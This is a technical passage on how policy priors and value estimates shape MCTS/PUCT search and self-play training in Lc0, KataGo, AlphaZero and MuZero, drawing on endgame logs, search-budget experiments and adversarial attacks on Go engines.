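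**In position 2, the prior and the value are both wrong.** Kc3 has the highest prior and the highest value, so with fixed values the formula predicts that it never loses the lead. In the log, however, Kd3's Q overtakes Kc3's at about 6,000 simulations, and Lc0 switches to Kd3 at about 12,000.

The value estimate was mainly responsible for keeping the wrong move, Kc3, ahead of Kd3 at 1,600 simulations. According to the formula, Kc3 would get about 82% of the visits with the initial values and equal priors, but 53% with equal values and the actual priors.

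Between 6,000 and 12,000 simulations, Kd3 had to catch up in visits. The prior does not explain this delay either, because at 12,000 a value gap of about 0.002 is enough to offset its preference for Kc3. If Kd3 had received every simulation after the values crossed, it would have drawn level before 12,000, since it already had some visits. The search must therefore have kept dividing its simulations between the moves.

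**In position 3, a short search does worse than the policy.** The policy gives the winning move, Kb5, a slightly higher probability than the drawing move, Kd6, but the value network rates Kd6 slightly higher. If the values stayed fixed, the search should abandon Kb5 after at most about 26 simulations and never return to it. Lc0 played Kd6 with 400 simulations but Kb5 with 800 and 1,600. Up to about 400 simulations, the positions below Kd6 had better evaluations than those below Kb5. Deeper in the tree, the network evaluated the positions after Kb5 more accurately, and Kb5's average value rose.

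**Position 4: the error lasts beyond 1,600 simulations.** Here, too, the policy is right by a small margin, preferring d4. The value estimate favors Kb3 by 0.040, which outweighs that margin so easily that, by the formula, the search should switch to Kb3 at about one simulation. Lc0 played Kb3 with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

From about 1,500 simulations, the score of d4 stayed above that of Kb3, and the search visited it more often. At 2,200, the Q of d4 rose sharply, and from 2,700 Lc0 played d4. Haque shows that the rise came from a line in which both pawns become queens and White then gives a series of checks. The fifteenth turn from the root is a queen check on a1, after which the network's estimates are above 0.99. The search had reached positions that the value network could evaluate correctly, though it had not reached checkmate.

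We can use the log to work out how much Q had changed before the jump. If the initial values had stayed fixed up to 2,200 simulations, the equal-score formula would give Kb3 about 1,650 visits and d4 about 550, ignoring the other legal moves. If d4 then received every simulation, it would overtake Kb3 at about 3,300. It overtook at 2,700, so Kb3 can have been at most 500 visits ahead at 2,200. A lead of 500 corresponds to a value gap of about 0.014, roughly a third of the initial one, so the gap had narrowed well before the search found the decisive line.

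The formula correctly predicts that control passes from the policy prior to the value estimate within a few simulations in Positions 1, 3 and 4. It cannot predict from the initial value estimates when the program finds the right move in Positions 2, 3 and 4, because that depends on what the value network returns deeper in the tree. A calculation for a real move therefore needs the Q value logged at the number of simulations being considered.

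### When search overrules a correct policy

In some positions, search replaced a good move with a bad one, which the mistake totals don't show. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy was right but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. Seventeen are pawn against pawn and two are pawn against rook. They make up at least 21% of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. So search removed nearly all the policy's mistakes, but a substantial part of the remainder came from the value estimate outweighing a correct prior.

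The same pattern appears with five pieces. Haque tested 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, a 1% sample. The policy alone made mistakes in 1.86% of them, and search reduced this to 0.086% at 400 simulations and 0.028% at 1,600. In 27 positions, the policy was right and all three searches were wrong. These positions account for about 12% of the mistakes left at 1,600 simulations.

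In one of these positions, the search preferred the policy's winning rook move for the first 36 simulations. A drawing king move then had the highest Q, and another drawing move had the most visits from 3,753 to 80,187 simulations. After that, Lc0 switched to a winning king move rather than return to the policy's rook move. Lc0 would therefore play a winning move at 20 simulations, a drawing move at 1,600 and a winning move again at 100,000.

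Such disagreements also occur outside chess. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compared AlphaZero's outputs with true game-tree values and found many positions where the policy chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

Haque concludes that the value estimate guides the search in the long run, because Q dominates the sum Q + U as visits accumulate. The plots support this for the choice between root moves, but the priors keep more influence deeper in the tree.

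### Moves with very low priors

In all four positions, the correct move's prior was close to its rival's, with the lowest ratio, 0.88, in Position 2. No prior in the table is below 0.07, so the search tried every listed move almost immediately. The cases therefore test whether the value estimate controls the choice between moves the search has examined, but not whether a tiny prior can keep the search from examining a good move.

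The thesis does not fill this gap, because the policy ranked a correct move first in all 46 positions it lists. The closest case to a move being excluded from the search is in the longest win of the five-piece endgame, where the search selected one king move only twice. That move had both the lowest prior and the lowest value, but it loses, so the search missed nothing.

A larger and newer test uses positions in which the policy's first choice is wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer of Lc0's network had ranked the solution first, but the final policy did not. They ran the engine with its default settings and recorded how often it played the solution's first move:

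| Search budget, nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The formula predicts that the value estimate takes over from the prior at about this speed. The solution's median prior was 0.159. If the policy's preferred move had a prior of 0.5 and a value 0.5 lower than the solution's, the two moves would be level at about six simulations. The prior of 0.5 and the value gap of 0.5 are assumptions, but a large gap is realistic because the network's average estimate of the chance of winning rose from 21.6% before the solution move to 75.6% after it.

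A prior of 0.159 is low for the best move but far above what a move needs to be visited. With Lc0's defaults, the required prior after flattening is about 0.006 for a visit within 800 simulations and about 0.004 within 2,048. The puzzles also favor search because Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the policy gives each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 0.5. Low priors on those moves therefore could not keep the search from finding the win.

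Another of their experiments provides weak evidence about exclusion. They also searched each puzzle with the settings of Lc0's training games, in which every unvisited root move starts with the value of a certain win, so the search tries each one at least once, whatever its prior. This search missed the solution in 49 puzzles (0.6%) with a median of 861 visits, while the ordinary engine missed 2.2% with 800. Exclusion may account for part of the difference, but the two searches also differ in their exploration constant, policy temperature, root noise and pruning. In most of the 49 puzzles, the value network rated the position after the solution as losing, so the prior did not prevent the program from playing it.

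Very long searches can also fail without excluding the correct move. In a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Lc0 missed a forced mate after 60 million nodes, although the correct first move had a prior of 7.4% and received over four million visits.

In the four-piece endgames, 70 mistakes remained at 1,600 simulations. Position 2, one of the 19 listed positions, is among them, and Haque gives no priors or visit counts for the other 69. Repeating those 69 searches with VerboseMoveStats would directly test whether the prior or the value estimate caused each mistake. If none of the correct moves had a visit, the prior excluded them at the root. If a correct move had hundreds of visits and a low Q, the error lay in the evaluations below it.

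## Testing control by replacing the prior or finding errors in the value estimate

The equal-score formula can be applied to a search log to estimate whether the prior or the value mattered more, but this assumes that the logged Q values would stay the same if the priors changed. A more direct test is to change one component, repeat the search and see whether the program plays the same move.

### Four tests

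The simplest test removes the search and plays the move with the highest prior. If the full search plays a different move, it changed the policy's choice. If it plays the same move, either the prior or the value estimate may have been enough by itself. In tests over whole games, some experiments always play the move with the highest prior, while others draw moves at random according to the priors, which usually produces weaker play. If the policy always gives the best move a probability of 0.9, a player that draws 50 moves per game this way will play at least one other move in 99.5% of games.

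The next test is to give every legal move the same prior and search again. In the earlier two-move example, A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0, and B has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.2. With equal priors, the search favors B almost at once. The original program plays A at 50 simulations, so the prior determines its move at that point. At 1,000 simulations both versions play B, so the prior no longer determines the move.

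This test is harder to interpret in a real tree, because changing the priors below the root also changes the Q values at the root. If a position has 35 replies with equal priors, its first few dozen visits may try nearly every reply once, so its average includes bad replies that the policy would have avoided. Changing only the root priors avoids this problem. Setting a very high policy temperature in Lc0 does not, because it makes the priors more equal throughout the tree. At a temperature of 10, a move with an original prior of 0.9 has only about twice the prior of a move that started at 0.001.

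To test the value estimate, we can set every evaluation to the same number. The Q values are then equal, the distance α − Q is λ for every move, and the equal-score formula gives each move a share equal to its prior. The program plays the policy's first choice at any budget, except where finished games supply real results. A more informative test is to add a fixed amount to all evaluations below one root move and find the smallest amount that changes the program's choice. If 0.01 is enough and the value network is often wrong by 0.1, the choice depends on differences that the network cannot measure reliably. Substituting another value network can mislead if its values are on a different scale, because the change of scale alone alters their weight relative to the prior.

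The last test repeats the search at increasing budgets. The PUCT calculation predicts a switch from the move with the highest prior to one with a higher Q, but more simulations also change Q. We can separate the two effects by putting the Q values from the longer search into the equal-score formula with the λ of the shorter one. If the new move already ranks first, the new evaluations caused the switch, and the smaller λ was not needed.

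### Planning without the prior in a learned model

He et al. applied the uniform-prior test to their MuZero agents, which plan with a learned model. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on Atari Breakout. They compared four kinds of search, combining either the policy prior or a uniform prior with either the learned model or the true one. As a baseline, they ran the policy without search.

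To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of search paths with random rollouts in the model. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

With a uniform prior, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked after some training, but it needed more simulations than the same search in the true model and levelled off at a lower score. With the policy prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning in the true model did. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never beat the policy alone.

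The comparison with the true model suggests that the failures occurred because the uniform prior sent the search into parts of the learned model that were wrong, where more simulations did not correct the model. From the failures alone, one might conclude instead that the prior had been choosing the actions and that search contributed little. If a good prior only saves time, its advantage should shrink as the budget grows, because a longer search finds the good actions anyway. In the learned model, the policy prior's advantage was larger than in the true model, except in Breakout, and it did not shrink quickly with more simulations.

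He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The search followed paths with larger value prediction errors under the uniform prior than under the policy prior. For Lunar Lander, the explanation is inferred from the same pattern, and it fits Breakout less well.

A program can therefore play much worse under a uniform prior even though values decide its choices, because the prior had kept the search in positions where those values were accurate. The experiment replaced the value network with rollouts, so it does not test that network directly. AlphaZero and Lc0 search with the exact rules, so they have no model errors of this kind, but their value networks can still be less accurate for positions that the policy rarely reaches.

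Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of errors in the value estimate. They replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, keeps the highest value it finds instead of an average, and plays the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator and the value network was the only learned component.

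The clearest case is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It has five actions, so after five simulations each action's value comes from a single evaluation, not an average. Choosing the action with the highest value performed much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value errors are larger for actions that the policy rarely takes.

### How much search adds at play time

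Hamrick and colleagues also measured how well MuZero plays when it uses search in training but not afterwards. Both versions in the table used search in training, but the first drew its training actions from the policy and the second from the visit distribution. The last column gives the score without search, on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Task | Simulations | Score without search | Score with search | Share of full score |
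|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 50 | 203 | 620 | 33% |
| Go on a 9×9 board, games won | 150 | 40% | 72% | 56% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 50 | 692 | 788 | 88% |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 25 | 85% | 97% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 50 | 41,960 | 45,347 | 93% |
| Cheetah (running) | 50 | 840 | 886 | 95% |
| Minipacman | 10 | 300 | 310 | 97% |
| Hero | 50 | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100% |

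The median is 90%, so in most of these tasks the policy alone was nearly as good as the whole program. Only Acrobot and Go gained a lot from search at play time. The opponent in Go was Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. The value estimate may still have had a large influence on the policy, because the policy had learned to imitate searches that used it.

The same agents did not generally improve with much longer searches. At 625 simulations, the median score across seven tasks, excluding Go, was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the normal budget. Scores rose on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman, and showed no clear trend on the other four. With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, scores on every task except Hero tended to improve as the budget grew, though the median gain was about two points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator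 gave the search information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

### Strength against search budget

The benefit is much larger in board games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength at different search budgets. Its best network at the time gained about 325 Elo from a search of 8 simulations and 1,762 from one of 512. Between those budgets, each doubling added an average of about 240 Elo, enough to win 80% of games against the version with half the search. The first three doublings, up to 8 simulations, added an average of only about 110. This fits the PUCT calculation, in which a better move with a very small prior needs a value advantage of nearly 0.9 to overtake the policy's choice when c = 1.25 and there are only 8 simulations.

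Wang and colleagues also collect ratings for earlier programs. A replica of AlphaZero gained 1,040 Elo in Go when its budget rose from 800 to 16,000 simulations, again about 240 per doubling. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, and a version of the program trained for three days reached about 4,500 with search. These two figures come from different networks, so their difference only roughly measures what search added. Hamrick and colleagues note that MuZero's developers found that additional simulations helped in Go.

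*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) found that more simulations also helped AlphaZero-style agents at small budgets in Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex. In versions of five games where thinking used up time, a small learned policy that chose the budget for each move did better than any fixed budget. Part of that advantage came from acting quickly when a delay would have hurt, but it also suggests that an average strength curve hides large differences between positions in how much search helps.

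An Elo curve can also fail to reveal errors in the value estimate, because most of these ratings come from games between closely related programs. If both programs misjudge the same kind of position, neither will deliberately steer the game towards it, so the error hardly affects the ratings.

### Attacks that exploit the value network

Wang and colleagues trained adversary programs to find such errors. The adversaries learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and during their own search they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. They lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by playing better Go in general.

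The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. When both players pass, the game ends and the rules determine the score. After KataGo's last move, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a margin of about 135 points, but KataGo was one move from losing by about 86 points.

A search of 32 simulations was enough to remove this weakness. The adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 simulations. A version that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88% at 8 simulations and 8% at 16, but neither version won any games at 32 or more. The opponent refutes a bad pass by passing too, which ends the game, so the search gets the true result from the rules.

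Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and trained a new adversary. This one lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. Human players of KataGo's strength would easily see the danger.

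Search helped much less against this attack. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so their standard errors are about 5 and 6 percentage points. Ten million simulations took over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The win rate could have fallen even if KataGo judged the positions no better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as though KataGo did not search, so its predictions become less accurate when KataGo searches more. A longer search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings for unrelated reasons. To exclude these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and searched it with different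 budgets. They did the same for six other positions where the capture came three moves after the decisive mistake.

| Simulations | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the 10 positions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct choices in the 6 short traps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

More search therefore corrected many of the mistakes, but further training against stronger opponents taught the adversary to set longer traps. Against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. In the games the further-trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo lost with a million simulations and searched each with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

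These failures alone do not show whether the value or the prior was responsible. At a billion simulations, with c = 1.25 and a starting value 0.2 below the leader's, the search tries any root move with a prior above about 0.0005%, so the prior probably did not keep the saving move from being tried. But it may have kept the search away from the capture. If four of the moves leading to the capture each get 1% of the visits at their positions, at most ten of the billion simulations reach the end of the line. The value network's error would then persist because the prior leaves the line that exposes it almost unexplored. To test this, we would need P, V, Q and n for every position on the capturing line.

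### Retraining and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations with a variation of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One defense alternated nine times between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. New adversaries beat all of them, mostly with ring attacks. The transformer program lost 78% of its games at 65,536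 simulations, so convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

The table shows how much KataGo benefited from longer searches. The last column converts each fall in the adversary's win rate into KataGo's Elo gain per doubling of its search budget, rounded to the nearest ten.

| KataGo version | Adversary's wins, shorter search | Adversary's wins, longer search | Elo per doubling |
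|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 40 |
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 50 |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 40 |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| After nine rounds, separate adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |

In ordinary play, KataGo gained about 240 Elo per doubling up to 512 simulations, and Wang and colleagues' extrapolation for an older network implies about 150 per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000. Against most of the ring attacks, a doubling gained it a third of that or less, although some of the samples are small. But the attack in the last row depended on errors that a moderate search could find, and against it KataGo gained as much from search as it does against normal opponents.

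Tseng and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as a measure of robustness. They plot a program's win rate as its search budget grows, both against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed budget. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary, search is not correcting the errors that the adversary exploits. The comparison detects errors that an ordinary budget sweep misses, but only if someone has trained an adversary to find them.

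Go networks also misjudge rare patterns when no adversary has set them up. In *ishinoshita*, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem with two such patterns in which Black can save a group. An AlphaZero-style network favored White in two consecutive positions, with values of 0.99 for White and then −0.61 for Black. The paper suggests that such patterns are too rare in the training data. A solver, which looks for a proof instead of relying on the estimates, solved the problem with about 522,000 nodes in one version and 47,000 in another.

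### When more search corrects errors and when it selects them

One interpretation of these results is that a longer search corrects the networks by replacing their initial estimates with evidence from deeper positions. Another is that it selects the value network's errors, because the move with the highest estimated value is often one whose value is overestimated.

The selection effect occurs even if the network is unbiased. Suppose all legal moves are equally good and their value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.08, the highest of 10 by 0.15, and the highest of 250 by 0.28. A prior that limits the choice to a few moves therefore reduces the effect. If errors are larger for moves that the policy rarely plays, as Hamrick and colleagues suggest, removing the prior increases the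 effect further.

PUCT reduces this effect by revisiting the move that looks best and averaging the new results. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 evaluations cuts the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01, so an overrated move soon loses its advantage. An error shared by all the positions below a move, such as KataGo's misevaluation of the ring, does not average out. The search corrects such an error only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

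Both effects can occur in the same search. Suppose A is the better move, with a prior of 0.9 and a correct value estimate of 0.2. B has a prior of 0.1 and a true value of 0, but the network gives every position below it a value of 0.3. With c = 1.25, the program plays A up to 400 simulations and then switches to B. If the search finds the refutation when B has 10,000 visits, and every later evaluation below B is 0, B's average falls. The two moves have equal visits again at about 28,000 simulations, and after that the program plays A.

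Comparing budgets of 100 and 10,000 would suggest that more search makes this program worse, while comparing 10,000 and 100,000 would suggest that it makes the program better. In one of the endgames in the previous section, Lc0 likewise switched from a winning move to a drawing one and back. If the refutation is too deep to find, the program never switches back and keeps playing B at every feasible budget above 400.

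The correcting effect should therefore dominate when the search can reach the decisive positions and the network or the rules evaluate them correctly, as in the early pass in Go and most of the small chess endgames. Selection is the greater danger when the network misjudges a whole class of positions, when the prior leads away from the refutation, or when an opponent deliberately sets up such positions. KataGo's results on the Go endgame problems discussed earlier improved with search at first and then got worse, which is consistent with selection.

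More search can lower scores even when the model is exact. Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents on mazes not seen in training. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, scores rose further but still began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Because the simulator made no prediction errors, Hamrick and colleagues attribute that decline to the value and policy networks.

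Averaging can also make longer searches worse even when the network has no errors, as Nguyen and Ramanujan proved for UCT. A success rate that falls as search grows therefore doesn't by itself show that errors in the value network are the cause. If the rate also falls when exact values replace the network's estimates, the averaging is causing the decline.

In a position without a known answer, the log is a partial check. If a newly preferred move's Q keeps falling as it gets more visits, the search probably chose it because its early evaluations were too high. If Q stays level, the value estimate may be right, or the network may be making the same error everywhere below the move. A second network can help only if it does not share the error. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong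 Go program. A human expert who copied the ring attack also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations. For these positions, an amateur Go player would be a better check than another program trained by self-play.

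## How training copies search results back into the prior

The tests in the previous section treat the prior and the value estimate as separate inputs to a search, but the two are linked in a program that learns from its own games. Training adjusts the policy network to match the results of earlier searches, which value estimates helped produce.

### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop for AlphaGo Zero. The program plays against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. For every position it stores the visit distribution at the root, π, and once the game is over it adds the result, z, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move. Training then changes the network so as to reduce

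(z − v)² − sum of π · ln p

where v is the network's value estimate and p is the probability its policy gives each move. (A further small term discourages large network weights.) The first part is smallest when v equals the average result of games from such positions, and the second when p equals π. If similar positions have different visit distributions, the best single prediction is their average.

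The improved network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero generated games in batches of 25,000 and trained on the latest 500,000, so some of its targets came from searches 20 batches old.

A game provides a policy target for every move but only one result to train the value network. Short searches help the value network because they allow more games, but the policy needs long ones. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* explains that a short search usually stays close to the prior, so training on it improves the policy little. With KataGo's c of 1.1, a better move with a very small prior needs a value advantage of about 0.22 to get half the visits at 100 simulations, but only 0.09 at 600. KataGo at first used 100 simulations on three quarters of its moves and 600 on the rest, and trained only on positions from the longer searches. Using the same number of simulations for every move lowered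 its strength by 87 Elo in a two-day comparison.

### One move through three rounds

Suppose move B has a prior of 0.02 and a value of 0.05. Move A has a prior of 0.6, the other moves share the remaining 0.38, and every move except B has a value of 0. The program uses 800 simulations with c = 1.25, so λ is 0.0442. We assume that the values stay fixed and that training copies each visit distribution perfectly into the next round's priors.

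| Round | Prior of A | Prior of B | A's share of visits | B's share of visits | Most-visited move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 49% | 20% | A |
| 2 | 49% | 20% | 31% | 49% | B |
| 3 | 31% | 49% | 17% | 72% | B |

In round 1, α is 0.0544, so B's share is 0.0442 × 0.02 / 0.0044, or about 20%. The program still plays A, but B's prior is now ten times as large. In round 2, B becomes the most-visited move. By round 3, the policy network gives B the highest prior before any search.

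Each round multiplies the ratio of B's prior to A's by (α − Q of A) / (α − Q of B), which is 12.5 in the first round, 3.7 in the second and 2.7 in the third. B's prior starts at a thirtieth of A's and ends at four times A's, all because of a value difference of 0.05. Because the rounds compound, they use only 2,400 simulations in total, whereas a single search from the original priors would need about 7,300 to give B 72% of the visits.

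A real network learns more slowly. Most positions occur only once in training, so B's prior rises only as far as the network generalizes from similar positions.

### Old estimates against new ones

If we removed the search in round 3, the program would still play B because B's prior is high. That prior is high only because of the value estimates in rounds 1 and 2, so crediting the prior alone would overlook those estimates. In a self-trained program, a conflict between prior and value is therefore partly a conflict between old and new value estimates.

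Old value estimates can continue to affect which move the program plays, through the prior, for a while after the value network improves. Suppose that after round 3 the value network improves and now rates B 0.05 below its rivals. In the next search, B still gets 44% of the visits and A 34%, so the program plays B. One round later, A gets 47% and B 23%. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training can show this sequence. If B's backed-up value was already higher before its prior rose, the increase in the prior probably came from the value estimate.

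In a related training method, we can calculate exactly how much each old estimate counts. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy without any search, using a network that estimates the value of each move directly. Their target for the next policy is

new P proportional to P^w · exp(Q / s)

Two penalties determine w and s. One discourages changing the policy, and the other discourages concentrating it on a few moves. If the policy matches its target every round, the logarithm of the prior becomes a weighted sum of all past values of Q, in which an estimate from j rounds ago counts w^j times as much as the latest. With penalty weights of 1 and 0.5, w is 2/3, so an estimate from three rounds ago counts about 30% as much.

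Some forgetting helps keep training stable. In a simple two-player guessing game, the policies converged at these settings but cycled when w was 0.77. Across five board games, the method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods.

Training doesn't copy everything that search finds into the prior. At five seconds per move, search still added about 2,100 Elo to AlphaGo Zero's final network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that even in tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played well with search but much worse when it sampled moves from its policy. The randomness of sampling accounts for some of that loss.

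The original AlphaGo never trained its policy prior on search results. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of the policy's games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained program was beating it within 24 hours of training. If the policy learns to predict human moves and the value network learns to predict who wins, the two can disagree even when both are perfectly accurate. More training does not remove this disagreement, so choosing between the prior and the value means choosing between imitating people and winning.

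### Unvisited moves get a target of zero

The training target is the visit distribution, so a move the search never visits gets a target of zero, whether or not the move is bad. Training then lowers the move's prior, so the search is less likely to visit it in the next round. For example, halving a prior of 0.001 can raise the number of simulations needed for a first visit from 57,600 to 230,000.

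The prior of an unvisited move falls gradually. A training step changes the network's raw score for a move in proportion to π − p, so it only slightly lowers the score of a move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits. Training on similar positions where the same kind of move succeeded can raise the score again.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* makes three objections to visit counts as training targets:

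- When the search discovers a promising position, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the discovery. The equal-score formula uses Q directly and responds at once.
- Visit counts are whole numbers. With five simulations, every target is a multiple of 20%.
- Training can raise a move's prior only if the search visited the move, and PUCT chooses moves deterministically, so it may exclude the same move every time.

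The paper's remedy is to train on the exact solution of the equal-score formula. This helped a reduced MuZero playing Ms. Pac-Man at 5 simulations but made no noticeable difference at 50. The full method, which also uses the exact solution to choose moves inside the tree, clearly beat ordinary MuZero at small budgets, but ordinary MuZero came close to it from about 24 simulations. Using the exact solution inside the tree gave a small improvement at both 5 and 50 simulations, probably because positions deeper in the tree have few visits even in a long search. Results were similar on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task with about 30 effective actions. With the exact solution, the agent did better at low budgets, while at 50 simulations it learned faster but reached the same final score.

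The exact solution never gives a move a target of zero, but an unvisited move's target still depends on the value the program assumes for it. If that value is 0.3 below the value of a dominant leading move, then at 800 simulations the formula lowers a prior of 0.001 to about 0.00013 in one round, even though the search never evaluated the move.

Changing the search rule also changes the training target. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that PUCT divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors when all values are equal, so a search that finds no difference between moves leaves the policy nearly unchanged. If the bonus shrank with the square of the visit count, priors of 0.9 and 0.1 would instead become 0.75 and 0.25 after one round of training, and 0.63 and 0.37 after two. In KataGo's informal tests, some alternative rules won more games but disrupted training.

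### Noise and forced visits

AlphaGo Zero gives unlikely moves a chance by adding noise to the priors at the root during self-play:

P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

Here η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which is small enough to put most of the probability on a few moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau, 2023) reports that AlphaZero used 0.03 for Go, 0.15 for shogi and 0.3 for chess. KataGo sets the parameter by dividing 10.8 by the number of legal moves, which gives about the same values for Go and chess.

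With 1,600 simulations, c = 1.25 and a starting value 0.3 below the leader's, a move needs a prior of at least 0.006 to get a visit. On an empty Go board, we estimate that this noise raises a move's prior from 0.001 to that level in about 3% of searches, or for roughly a dozen of the 362 moves in any one search.

KataGo's developer noticed that a good move found through noise could get a poor first evaluation and then no further visits. Noise also promotes mostly bad moves, and their visits enter the training target. If noise raises a bad move's prior from 0.1% to 5% and its value is 0.3 below the leader's, the move gets about 8 of 1,600 visits. Its training target is then 0.5%, five times the original prior. Trudeau argues that this slows learning because it partly trains the policy to reproduce the noise.

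KataGo addresses both problems. Once a root move has received a visit, the search forces it to have at least

√(2 · P · N)

visits, where P includes the noise. For a prior of 0.05 and 600 simulations, this is 8 visits. Because of the square root, the forced visits become a smaller share of the total as the search grows.

Before training, KataGo removes the extra visits from the target. It subtracts up to the forced number from every move except the most-visited one, but stops before the move's PUCT score would reach that of the most-visited move. It then drops any move left with a single visit. In the example, a move 0.3 worse than the most-visited move keeps about 4 of its 8 visits, and a move 1.0 worse disappears from the target. A move that the forced visits show to be good keeps those visits.

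Without forced visits and pruning, KataGo's rating after a two-day run was 1,276 instead of 1,329, and training took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength. The experiment removed both methods together, so their separate effects are unknown. The methods made little difference early in the run and more later, perhaps because a trained policy excludes more moves.

### The Gumbel method

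*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case where search makes a policy worse. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Drawing a move from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to evaluate the two most likely moves, then plays the better one, always gets 0.

Their method draws the moves to search at random, in four steps:

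- It adds an independent random number, g, from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each prior. The move with the highest total is then exactly a random draw from the policy.
- It searches the moves with the highest totals, which form a random sample without repeats.
- It adds a multiple of Q to each searched move's total.
- It plays the move with the highest new total.

Adding a multiple of Q can replace the original top move only with one whose Q is at least as high. The original top move was drawn from the policy, so the final choice is on average at least as good as the policy, even with very few simulations. In the example, a sample of two moves includes the third move 49% of the time, so the average value rises from 0.2 to 0.49 if Q is weighted heavily enough to determine the choice.

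The guarantee requires correct values. Oren and colleagues note that when values are approximate, a policy can improve by the search's estimates without playing the actual game any better.

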